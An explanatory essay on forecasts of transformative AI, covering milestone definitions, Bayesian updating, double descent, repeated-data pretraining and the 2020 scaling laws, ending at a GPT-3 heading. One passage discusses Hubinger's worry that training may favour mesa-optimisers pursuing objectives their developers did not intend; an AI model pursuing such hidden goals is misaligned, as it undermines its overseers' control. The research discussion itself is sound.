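# How forecasts of transformative AI respond to findings about scaling and generalisation

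## What an AI timeline forecast is and how evidence should change it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Most of the interest is in transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Foundations, governments and AI companies use these forecasts to decide how urgently to prepare, but the forecasts differ by decades. Forecasters disagree partly about technical evidence, much of which concerns scaling or generalisation. Scaling is how an AI system's performance changes as its developers make it larger and train it for longer. Generalisation is how well the system handles cases that its training did not include.

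Whether a finding about scaling ought to move a forecast depends, to begin with, on what the forecast is a forecast of.

### Milestones

The term transformative AI comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or the industrial revolution. Because this leaves a great deal to judgement, Karnofsky added a longer definition that any one of three developments would satisfy. The first is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a transition. The second is AI that can perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. The third is a technology with AI at its centre, such as autonomous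 weapons, that drives the transition itself. None of these requires a machine with the full range of human abilities. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, reported that most people who encountered the short definition misunderstood it.

Nobody can observe an effect on that scale until it is well under way, so forecasters usually forecast a capability instead. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and asked them to consider feasibility, not adoption. Other sources define HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses it for human-level machine intelligence, which only requires machines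 to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. In *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses HLMI to mean AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes physical work.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. People use it for AI that can do almost everything, which is too vague to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one of the more exact definitions: a system on the market that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

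The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model of AI progress, uses a series of narrower milestones instead. An Automated Coder is an AI that a leading AI company would choose to keep over all of its human software engineers. With the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher, the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls TED-AI.

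Forecasts of different milestones can't be compared directly. Grace and colleagues asked researchers about HLMI, the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and about the "full automation of labour", the point at which they could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI but not until 2116 for full automation, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why, though they suspect that the wording, or the effect of thinking through particular jobs first, contributed. Since forecasts for two such similar milestones can be 69 years apart, the gap between one person's date for an Automated Coder and another's date for AGI reveals little about how far the two disagree. Comparing their dates requires an estimate of how long the step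 from the first milestone to the second would take, which is itself a forecast.

Unstated conditions cause the same trouble. The HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its forecasters would from then on assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Some of them had already been making that assumption, although the group's published notes had implied the opposite.

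### How people state a forecast, and how they make one

A complete forecast is a curve that gives, for every future year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. People usually quote only one or two points on the curve. They either choose a year and give the probability, as Karnofsky did when he put at least 10% on transformative AI within 20 years, or choose a probability and give the year when the curve reaches it. The year when the curve reaches 50% is the median, which is the only figure most headlines report.

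A median alone doesn't show how a forecast's probability is spread over time. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085. The most likely year (the mode) is earlier than the median because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the Washington Post compared the group's old mode with a new median, which made the shift to later dates look larger than it was.

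A conditional median can also be mistaken for an overall one. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Their median year, 2050, assumes that this happens. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% chance implied by that median gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are both medians across a panel. The overall probability reaches 50% some time between 2050 and 2065.

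Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether forecasters are given a probability and asked for a year or given a year and asked for a probability, though in principle the two formats should agree. Researchers asked for years put the 50% point for HLMI 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues did not know which format is more accurate and gave them equal weight.

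Some forecasts are personal judgements. Karnofsky based his 10% on many undocumented conversations, the most detailed with a few technical advisers. Judgement can draw on any kind of argument, but outsiders can hardly check it. Other forecasts pool many people's answers, through surveys or platforms such as Metaculus, where users post probabilities and revise them. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points, fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves. Karnofsky had little faith in the surveys of the time because respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts, and because people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology.

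An explicit model replaces one large guess with several smaller ones and combines them arithmetically. The AI Futures Project gives a simple example based on the revenue of the leading AI companies, which in late 2025 was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. A lower growth rate gives a later date, and there is good reason to consider one, because every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The group's main model has many more inputs, some of them measurements and the rest what the group acknowledges are intuitive guesses. Running it repeatedly with different input values produces a distribution of dates. Forecasters may still use their judgement to adjust the result. Lifland's model gave a median of late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, mainly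 to allow for mistakes in the model and for data shortages that it left out.

### What training involves

The technical findings used in these forecasts are described in machine learning terms. A modern AI system is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. (Forecasters also use "parameters" for the inputs of their own forecasting models.) Training is the process of finding good values for the network's parameters. A program feeds the network examples from the training data, measures how wrong the output is, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, which grows with the number of parameters and the amount of data.

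Loss measures a language model's error. The model learns to predict text one word or piece of a word at a time, and its loss on each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is about 1.39 if that probability was one quarter and about 0.69 if it was one half. Researchers plot the average loss over a large body of text.

A network can reach a low loss on its training data by memorising it. Researchers therefore also compute the loss on examples held back from training, which measures narrow generalisation, to new cases of the same kind. Forecasts of transformative AI depend on broader generalisation, which is whether a system that predicts text well can also do work unlike anything in its data, such as original research. The cleanest measurements are of narrow generalisation, and much of the argument over timelines is about how much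 one can infer from them about the broader kind.

### Bayes' rule and a worked example

Suppose a forecaster is unsure whether scaling up current methods is enough to produce transformative AI, and gives that hypothesis 30%. If it is true, the forecaster thinks transformative AI by 2035 has a probability of 60%. If it is false, somebody must first discover something new, and the probability is 15%. The numbers are only for illustration. The forecast for 2035 is then

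0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.285, or 28.5%.

Now a finding arrives. Bayes' rule, the theorem that governs how a probability should respond to evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the finding, here 30:70, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio, which the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* also calls the Bayes factor, is the probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose the finding is twice as probable if scaling suffices as if it doesn't. The odds then go from 30:70 to 60:70. Dividing 60 by the sum of the two numbers, as *Introduction to Bayes' rule* does to convert odds to probabilities, gives 60/130, or about 46%. The forecast for 2035 becomes 0.46 × 0.60 + 0.54 × 0.15, or about 36%.

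A finding that doubled the odds on the hypothesis therefore added about seven points to the forecast. Findings that work through this hypothesis can move the forecast only between 15%, the forecaster's figure if scaling is certain not to suffice, and 60%, the figure if it is certain to suffice. The calculation also assumes that the finding affects the forecast only through the hypothesis. A discovery that made training much cheaper might raise the 60% itself.

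A surprising result should not change the forecast if it was equally unlikely under both hypotheses. If it had one chance in a thousand under each, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the forecast would stay at exactly 28.5%. Similarly, AI progress in 2025 could do little to favour either earlier or later dates for HLMI. The AI Futures Project reported that forecasters had on the whole been about right on benchmark scores, and that their median date for HLMI was 2030. Their accuracy lends little support to that date, because in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 did as well as those who expected it sooner, and if anything slightly better.

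### Conservation of expected evidence

Bayes' rule also requires a forecaster's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts they might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by the chance of each outcome. In the same example, an upcoming experiment might have an 80% chance of a positive result if scaling suffices and a 40% chance if it does not, which is again a ratio of 2. A positive result then has an overall chance of 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40, or 52%, and would raise the forecast for 2035 to about 36%. A negative result has a 48% chance and would lower the probability that scaling suffices to 12.5% and the forecast to about 21%. The weighted average of the two possible forecasts is 28.5%, the same as the current forecast.

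The same result holds for any experiment. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* states that the possible increases and decreases in a probability, each weighted by how likely it is, must cancel out. A forecaster who expects next year's findings, on average, to raise their probability of transformative AI by 2035 should raise it today.

Because this holds only on average, a forecaster can sometimes predict the likelier direction of a change, provided that many small moves one way balance a rare large move the other way, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in a 2023 essay. Even so, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. If someone at 1% thinks they are more likely than not to be at 2% later, the average of the probabilities they expect to hold is already above 1%.

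The rule applies to probabilities but not to medians. If a forecaster gives 60% to arrival in 2030 and 40% to arrival in 2050, and will learn next year which is correct, the median is 2030 today, but the average of next year's possible medians is 2038. The probability of arrival by 2040 is 60% today and averages 60% next year. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said he expected his next update to be towards somewhat shorter timelines, in part because of private information. This is coherent if he meant only that an update in that direction was more likely, or if he was describing how his median would probably move. If he meant that his probabilities for the near years would rise on average, he already had reason to raise them.

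New evidence should, on average, narrow a forecast's probability curve, though forecasters can't expect in advance that it will move the curve earlier or later. The AI Futures Project agreed in a reply to a reader, but added that a given year's data could easily widen the curve, especially if the data pointed to later dates and so spread the probability over more years.

### Why a median changes

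A median can change because evidence came in, because the forecaster repaired the argument, or because time passed and the milestone did not arrive.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of new evidence that AI coding had progressed faster over the previous few months than the group expected. The group's December 2025 model had put full automation of coding three to five years later than its April 2025 model. The group attributed that shift more to better modelling than to new observations, so the later date was mostly not evidence that AI progress had slowed. The April model had ignored that software improvements get harder to find, and it contained a bug.

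The two causes often occur together. In the early 2026 update, the group also switched to a revised version of its main data series, and Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of what an Automated Coder requires after a new model impressed him. A repair to the forecasting model can also leave the dates almost unchanged. By August 2026 the group had added two new methods to its model, and its medians had become only slightly earlier.

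A forecast should change as time passes without the milestone, even if there are no new findings. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the twenty years from 2027 to 2046, so that the median falls at the end of 2036. If 2027 passes without the milestone, nineteen years remain and the median moves to the middle of 2037. A forecaster who instead gives each year the same chance, provided the milestone hasn't already happened, must move the median a full year later every year to stay consistent. The change in a single week is tiny. According to a comment on the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, if an event has a 50% chance, spread evenly over ten years, an uneventful week typically changes the probability by about a tenth of a percentage point, and the only large change comes if the event occurs. These small changes add up over several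 years, so anyone measuring how far a particular finding moved a forecaster has to subtract them first.

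## Double descent: test error that falls again as networks grow

Until the late 2010s, statistical theory gave forecasters a reason to doubt that neural networks would keep improving as they grew. A model with too many parameters for its data should overfit, fitting the noise in its training examples along with the real pattern, and so do badly on new cases. In 2018 and 2019, researchers described double descent, in which error on new cases rises with model size, as the theory predicts, but falls again in still larger models.

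### The classical expectation

Statisticians divide a model's error on new cases into bias, variance, and noise that no model could predict. Bias is the error that arises when a model is too simple to express the real pattern. A straight line, for example, cannot follow a curve, however many data points there are. Variance is the error that arises when a model depends too closely on the particular examples in its training set. A wiggly line through every point, for example, would have looked quite different if the sample had been slightly different. As models grow, bias falls and variance rises, so test error, the error on held-back examples, should follow a U shape, falling to a minimum and then climbing. The sensible course was therefore to choose the model size at that minimum.

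*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) contrasts the classical statisticians' view that larger models are worse past a certain point with the practitioners' view that larger models are better. People who built neural networks mostly ignored the classical advice. Their networks had millions of parameters, enough to memorise a training set even when its labels were random, yet larger networks usually did better.

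### The experiments of 2018 and 2019

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that each rule holds on its own side of the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can just fit its training data exactly. Their cleanest experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a very simple network, which computes fixed random features of each image and learns only how to weight them. Test error first followed the classical U, then peaked at 10,000 features, one per training image, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, the error fell below the lowest achieved by any model below the threshold.

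Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve in an ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. Each image needs a score for each of ten possible digits, so the network has 40,000 numbers to fit, and test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters, or roughly 50 hidden units. This experiment was less clean because small networks often get stuck in poor solutions during training. They therefore started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of a smaller one, and those above it from random weights. When they used random weights throughout, the results varied much more, though they judged the double descent still clearly discernible.

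Nakkiran and colleagues, a group from Harvard and OpenAI, looked for double descent in the kinds of networks then in use. For image classification, they trained a five-layer network and ResNet18, a standard 18-layer design, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. For translation from German to English and from English to French, they trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They varied the networks' size by changing their width. In many runs they also added label noise by giving between 5% and 20% of the training images a random wrong label. The ResNets typically trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, which is far longer than usual.

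Test error peaked near the interpolation threshold in many settings, and label noise made the peak much larger. Without added noise, the ResNets showed only a plateau on CIFAR-10, but models still showed a peak on CIFAR-100 and in translation. Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise is not essential and that adding it is one way to make the data harder for the model to describe.

Training time has a similar effect to model size. A large ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise first improved on test images, then got worse as it came close to fitting its training set, and then improved again. The test error of a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data followed the classical U-shaped curve, so the network did best if training stopped early. A network too small to fit the data kept improving slowly. The second descent over training time depended more on label noise than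 the one over model size did. The summary of experiments records no second descent over training time in the settings tested without label noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues explained both patterns with one quantity, effective model complexity. This is the largest number of examples on which a given training procedure can reach approximately zero training error (in practice, at most 0.1). Wider networks and longer training both increase it. They conjectured that increasing it lowers test error when it is well below or well above the number of training examples, and can raise test error only when the two numbers are close. They had no formal rule for how close the numbers must be, and the width of the interval where test error can rise varied between settings.

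The conjecture also implies that more data can make a model worse. A bigger training set usually lowers the whole error curve, but it also moves the threshold to larger models, because a model needs more capacity to fit more examples. A network that was well beyond the threshold can then be at it. In one translation experiment, some transformers did worse with 18,000 training samples than with 4,000.

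Double descent also occurs outside deep learning. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) collects earlier observations of the peak, including theoretical work by the physicist Manfred Opper and others, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates the original discovery to about three decades before the 2018 paper. The effect appears in linear models too, where its mechanism is easiest to see.

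### A case simple enough to solve

Suppose there are *n* samples, each described by *p* features, and the true output is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise with variance σ². Least-squares regression finds the weights that minimise the squared error between the predictions and the observed outputs. If there are fewer features than samples, one set of weights is best, and it can't fit the noise exactly. If *p* equals *n*, exactly one set of weights fits every sample perfectly, including the noise. If *p* exceeds *n*, infinitely many sets fit perfectly, and the usual choice is the one with the least norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that gradient descent, the step-by-step method also used to train networks, reaches this solution by itself if all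 the weights start at zero.

An invented example shows what goes wrong at the threshold. In it, the true output is the sum of two features. Two samples have features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), so their outputs should be 2 and 2.1, but noise changes them to 2.1 and 2.0. The only weights that fit both samples are 3.1 and −1, far from the true weights of 1 and 1. For a new case with features (2, 1), they predict 5.2 instead of 3. If the model also has a third feature that doesn't affect the output and is 1 in the first sample and −1 in the second, the least-norm weights that fit both samples exactly are about 0.98, 1.02 and 0.10. The third feature's weight now fits most of the noise, and the prediction for the new case is 2.9 or 3.1, depending on whether its third feature is −1 or 1.

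Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived exact formulas for the case where the features are independent and normally distributed. The expected error due to variance is

σ²*p* / (*n* − *p* − 1) if *p* is at most *n* − 2,

σ²*n* / (*p* − *n* − 1) if *p* is at least *n* + 2,

and it is infinite in between. Hastie and colleagues obtained the same expressions without the "− 1" for very large *n* and *p*, and did not need the features to be normally distributed. With 100 samples and σ² = 1, the variance is about 1.0 for 50 features and 23.8 for 95. Past the threshold it comes down again, to 11.1 for 110 features and 0.11 for 1,000.

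When there are more features than samples, the error also includes bias, because the data don't determine some combinations of the true weights and the least-norm rule sets those to zero. This bias is *r*²(1 − *n*/*p*), where *r*² is the sum of the squared true weights. In the table, *r*² is 5 and the error excludes the noise in the new case, which no model can predict.

| Features (*p*) | Variance | Bias | Total |
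|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 95 | 23.75 | 0 | 23.75 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.45 | 11.57 |
| 181 | 1.25 | 2.24 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 4.50 | 4.61 |

The error has a clear peak, but the largest model is not the best. After the peak, the error falls to a second minimum at about 181 features and then climbs towards 5, the error of a model that always predicts zero. A model with 50 features has a far lower error than any model past the threshold. Each row is a separate problem in which all *p* features matter and *r*² stays the same. This simple case explains why error peaks and falls again, but it doesn't support the idea that larger models are always better.

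The same formulas show how adding data can raise the error, the subject of *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 110 features and 50 samples, the total error is about 3.6. Doubling the samples to 100 brings the model close to the threshold and raises the error to 11.6.

Whether the largest model is best depends on how the useful information is spread among the features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu studied a problem with 100 relevant features, 40 samples and little noise, in which the model sees only a random subset of the features. Their formula gives an expected error of 1.04 with no features, about 1.72 with 20 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is best. But if the modeller knows in advance which features are most useful and adds those first, the best model has no more features than there are samples. Hastie and colleagues also studied a case in which many features are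 noisy readings of a few hidden variables. Each extra feature then adds information about those variables, and error past the threshold can keep falling however many features are added. They note that neural networks show the same pattern.

Regularisation, which discourages complicated solutions during training, can remove the peak seen in unregularised models that fit their training data exactly. In regression, it usually penalises large weights. Belkin, Hsu and Xu point out that with the best possible penalty, the error curve Hastie and colleagues derived no longer has the double-descent shape.

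Researchers have not yet settled how much of this carries over to real networks. A network corresponds exactly to a linear model only when training barely changes the network's weights, whereas most networks learn their own features. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, a review from November 2026, describes a complete theory as still elusive, although researchers have worked out the linear cases rigorously.

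### Hubinger's reading and Shah's doubts

In *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (December 2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used double descent to infer which solutions training favours in large networks. Hubinger reasoned that at the threshold there may be only one realistic setting of the network's parameters that fits the training data perfectly. Larger networks have many such settings, and which one training finds depends on the inductive bias of the training method, its tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Because test error falls past the threshold, Hubinger concluded that this bias must favour solutions that generalise.

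A second post, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), concluded that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. They have more parameters, but if the inductive bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, a larger network that fits the data perfectly does so in a simpler way. Hubinger was arguing against a view he had heard from others, that the data will overwhelm any bias in the training method as datasets and models grow. This mattered to him because he was worried about mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which may not be the one their developers intended. A search procedure is a compact way to produce a lot of competent behaviour, so a preference for simplicity might favour it.

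Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, had read the 2018 paper and dismissed it. He found it unsurprising that error fell past the threshold in the random-feature experiment, because the least-norm rule has an effect only there. In the decision-tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues enlarged single trees up to the threshold and then began averaging many trees, which was already known to help. In the small networks, reusing weights had made the peak larger. Shah read the graphs as showing accuracy at the threshold of about 80% with reuse and 85% without, and thought the peak that remained without reuse could have been noise.

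The experiments of Nakkiran and colleagues convinced Shah that he had been wrong and that double descent was real. He still doubted that it was general, because most of the results needed label noise, and he distrusted the odd conclusion that "larger models are simpler" when it rested on an effect that appears only in some situations. He was also unsure of the mechanism, because developers usually apply regularisation throughout training and he did not see why it would fail to help at the threshold. Hubinger answered that training mainly reduces error on the data, and that inductive bias only affects which model results when several fit equally well, which few do at the threshold. Shah found this hard to reconcile with the second descent over training time, since a network would have to memorise the noise first in a bad way and later in a better one.

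Shah's other objection is more relevant to forecasts. He expected powerful AI systems to be severely underparameterised, meaning that they would have far too much training data to fit perfectly. Even the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, did not come close to fitting its training text. If Shah was right, future systems would be on the classical side of the threshold, and what happens beyond it would hardly matter. Hubinger largely agreed that these systems would be underparameterised, but maintained that double descent still showed that a larger model can do better by being simpler, not only by fitting more data.

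Other readers questioned the idea of simplicity itself. One commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* distinguished smoothness, where a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output, from short description length. A tall square wave takes few words to describe but isn't smooth. If training favours smooth functions, that is no particular reason to expect it to find compact search procedures. Double descent can't settle this, because we can't tell from test error which kind of simplicity lowered it. However, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* later supported part of Hubinger's claim, reporting that in the second descent larger models can be more compressible while fitting the training data about equally well.

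### What double descent implied for timelines

Hubinger's argument is about what large networks learn, and therefore how dangerous they might be. It gives no date for transformative AI. The separate argument for shorter timelines is that double descent removed a reason to expect scaling to fail, which was the classical account's prediction that networks would get worse once they became too large for their data.

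How far double descent should move a forecast depends on how much of the forecaster's doubt about scaling rested on the fear of overfitting. The forecaster in the earlier example gave 30% to the hypothesis that scaling up current methods suffices and 28.5% to transformative AI by 2035. If 7 of the 70 percentage points against scaling rested on that fear, and double descent removed all 7, the probability that scaling suffices would rise to 30/93, or about 32%, and the forecast for 2035 would rise by one point, to 29.5%. If 35 of the 70 points had rested on that fear, the forecast would rise to about 36%.

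By 2019, few people who followed the field can still have believed the classical warning that test error rises when models grow too large, because large networks had been beating small ones in image recognition since 2012. Double descent explained this known success. The explanation can make people more confident that the success will continue, but it is weaker evidence than the success itself.

There was also little sign that the peak had ever hindered developers. They commonly use early stopping, which means ending training when error on held-back examples stops improving, usually before the network has fitted its training set. Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledged that many of their effects disappear with ideal early stopping, although one peak survived in ResNets on CIFAR-100 without label noise. They never saw more data worsen performance under ideal early stopping. One of Hubinger's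 readers concluded that in realistic settings performance simply improves with more data and bigger models. The CIFAR-100 result makes that claim slightly too strong, but it is close to what practitioners would have seen.

Language models were even further from the threshold. Developers trained them mostly on fresh text, so passages were seldom repeated often enough for the models to memorise them, and the error during training was close to the error on new text. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. It describes the phenomenon as largely irrelevant in practice, but valuable because it made researchers re-examine the principles of deep learning.

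The finding could also be read as a warning that scaling might run into unexpected trouble. *Deep double descent*, OpenAI's own summary of the work, emphasised that neither the statisticians' rule nor the practitioners' rule always holds, and that bigger models or more data sometimes make things worse. But this happens only in a narrow range of model sizes, and making the model bigger still or regularising it fixes the problem.

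The clearest report of a changed timeline comes from a reader who commented on Hubinger's first post that understanding double descent had shaped their AI timelines "to a noticeable degree". The reader gave no number and did not say whether the dates had become earlier or later. No published forecast appears to have been numerically revised because of double descent.

The subject came up again in May 2022, when DeepMind released Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. Someone asked Shah, by then on DeepMind's safety team, whether Gato had shortened his timelines, and he said it hadn't really. Another participant replied that they had not foreseen double descent or grokking (a sudden, late improvement in generalisation during long training), and so expected more surprises. Shah hadn't foreseen them either, but said that, as far as he could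 tell, they had had approximately zero effect on what leading systems could do. The other participant then asked whether giant language models were themselves an example of double descent. Shah answered that, as he understood it, nobody trained those models to the interpolation threshold.

Shah did accept that a forecast should allow for surprises. But a surprise could also be a sudden slowdown in scaling, so he widened his timeline at both ends. Even if the median stays the same, a wider distribution puts more probability on both the next few years and the distant future. Any one finding has only a weak effect on this width, however. Double descent was one more example of researchers misunderstanding why their methods worked, and a forecaster who already expected such examples would have widened the forecast beforehand.

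### When the text runs out

The argument that language models see their data only once has weakened since 2022. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computation used for pretraining grows fourfold a year, while the stock of web text grows by only 3% a year. Developers who run out of new text before they run out of computing power can train on the same text repeatedly, which brings language models closer to the conditions of the 2019 experiments.

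According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over the same text were almost as useful as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit of further passes quickly shrank. Under their formula, loss always falls with more repetition, even if by very little, but Kim and colleagues found that loss eventually rises.

They tested this by training models on only 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, with no limit on computation. With standard settings, too many passes over the data made a 300-million-parameter model worse. Even after they tuned the number of passes for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. This is the classical overfitting that double descent was supposed to have made harmless, and it occurred in language models with several parameters for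 every token of data.

The remedy was stronger regularisation. Weight decay, which continually pulls a network's parameters towards zero, usually has a strength of 0.1 in pretraining, and the best value for the largest models turned out to be about 30 times as high. With weight decay tuned for each size, loss fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest. Kim and colleagues link this to the theory of double descent, which predicts for regression that optimal regularisation turns a curve with a peak into one that only falls. They fitted the results with the formula

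loss = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43,

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions. The formula puts the 1.4-billion-parameter model at about 3.47, so even an infinitely large model would improve on it by only 0.04. Regularisation makes it safe to enlarge a model on fixed data, but size can't replace the missing text.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the limit further. As the number of 300-million-parameter models grows without bound, the estimated limit is 3.34, or 3.27 after Kim and colleagues tuned the individual models for averaging. They estimated that the standard approach would need 5.17 times as much data as the best combination of all these methods to reach the same loss. The final system need not take a lot of compute to run, because a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the group's advantage.

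*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (October 2026) finds that the usual training recipes, which developers tuned for a single pass through the data, need changing when data is repeated. Smaller batches of examples work better, probably because the extra randomness discourages memorisation. Rearranging the documents into new sequences on every pass also helps. These changes make more repetitions worthwhile.

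Such methods could put off a shortage of text by roughly two and a half years. Under the common recipe of enlarging the model and its data in step, fourfold annual growth in computation requires about twice as much text each year, so a one-time saving of 5.17 times would cover about that many years of growth. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a saving estimated on 200 million tokens holds for the trillions that leading developers use. Kim and colleagues' extrapolation suggests that the saving persists with more data, but they did not test it at anything like that scale. A forecaster who had moved a date later to allow for data shortages, as Eli Lifland did in December 2025, has some reason to move it part of the way back. That reason rests on the measured saving in data and does not depend on the discovery of double descent.

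## The 2020 scaling laws and GPT-3

Double descent removed an objection to larger networks but did not show how much better they would get. In January 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University) found that a language model's loss falls along simple curves as developers add parameters, data or training compute. That May, OpenAI published results from GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times as large as its predecessor, and the trend continued. Several forecasters moved their timelines earlier.

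### Three power laws

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text, taken from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They fitted one formula for each of the three inputs:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.076 for *N* parameters,

loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / *D*)^0.095 for *D* tokens of data,

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050 for training compute *C*.

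Compute is measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. The large constants depend on how the text is divided into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents show how fast loss falls. Under a power law, each doubling of an input lowers the loss by the same percentage, about 5% for parameters, whatever the starting size. The trends held over roughly six factors of ten in parameters, eight in compute and more than two in data. The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

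Each formula applies only when the other inputs do not hold training back. The condition matters, as a fourth formula shows, which Kaplan and colleagues fitted to parameters and data together:

loss = [(6.4 × 10^13 / *N*)^0.74 + 1.8 × 10^13 / *D*]^0.103.

A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 22 billion tokens should reach a loss of about 2.37. With the same amount of data, a model with 10 billion parameters should reach about 2.12 and one with 100 billion about 2.02, but no model, however large, should get below 2.00. With unlimited data, the losses for these three model sizes would be about 2.32, 1.95 and 1.63.

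Kaplan and colleagues saw no double-descent peak, but noted that one might appear only with far longer training than usual. They also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training set. Loss on this text was higher than on text like the training set by a nearly constant amount, so the two fell together. This is somewhat broader generalisation, though still only in predicting text.

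### What more compute buys

The compute law assumes that developers choose the best model size for their budget and have enough data. With an exponent of 0.05, its returns diminish steeply:

| Compute multiplied by | Loss falls by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 100 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% |

The last row follows from the exponent, because halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20 (about a million), times the compute. A small error in the exponent makes a large difference when extrapolating this far. Kaplan and colleagues also derived an exponent of 0.054 from their other fits, which they considered in excellent agreement with 0.050, but at 0.054 halving the loss takes only about 380,000 times the compute.

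They did not expect the law to hold that far. Under their recipe, a tenfold increase in compute went mostly into making the model five times as large, while the data only doubled, though DeepMind researchers revised this recipe in 2022. With data growing so slowly, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data could support. The 2020 paper put that point at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, with a loss of about 1.7, though these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. It suggested that a model at that point might have extracted all the reliable information in text. Without a theory of why the laws held, the researchers had no good way to tell when to trust them.

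### GPT-3

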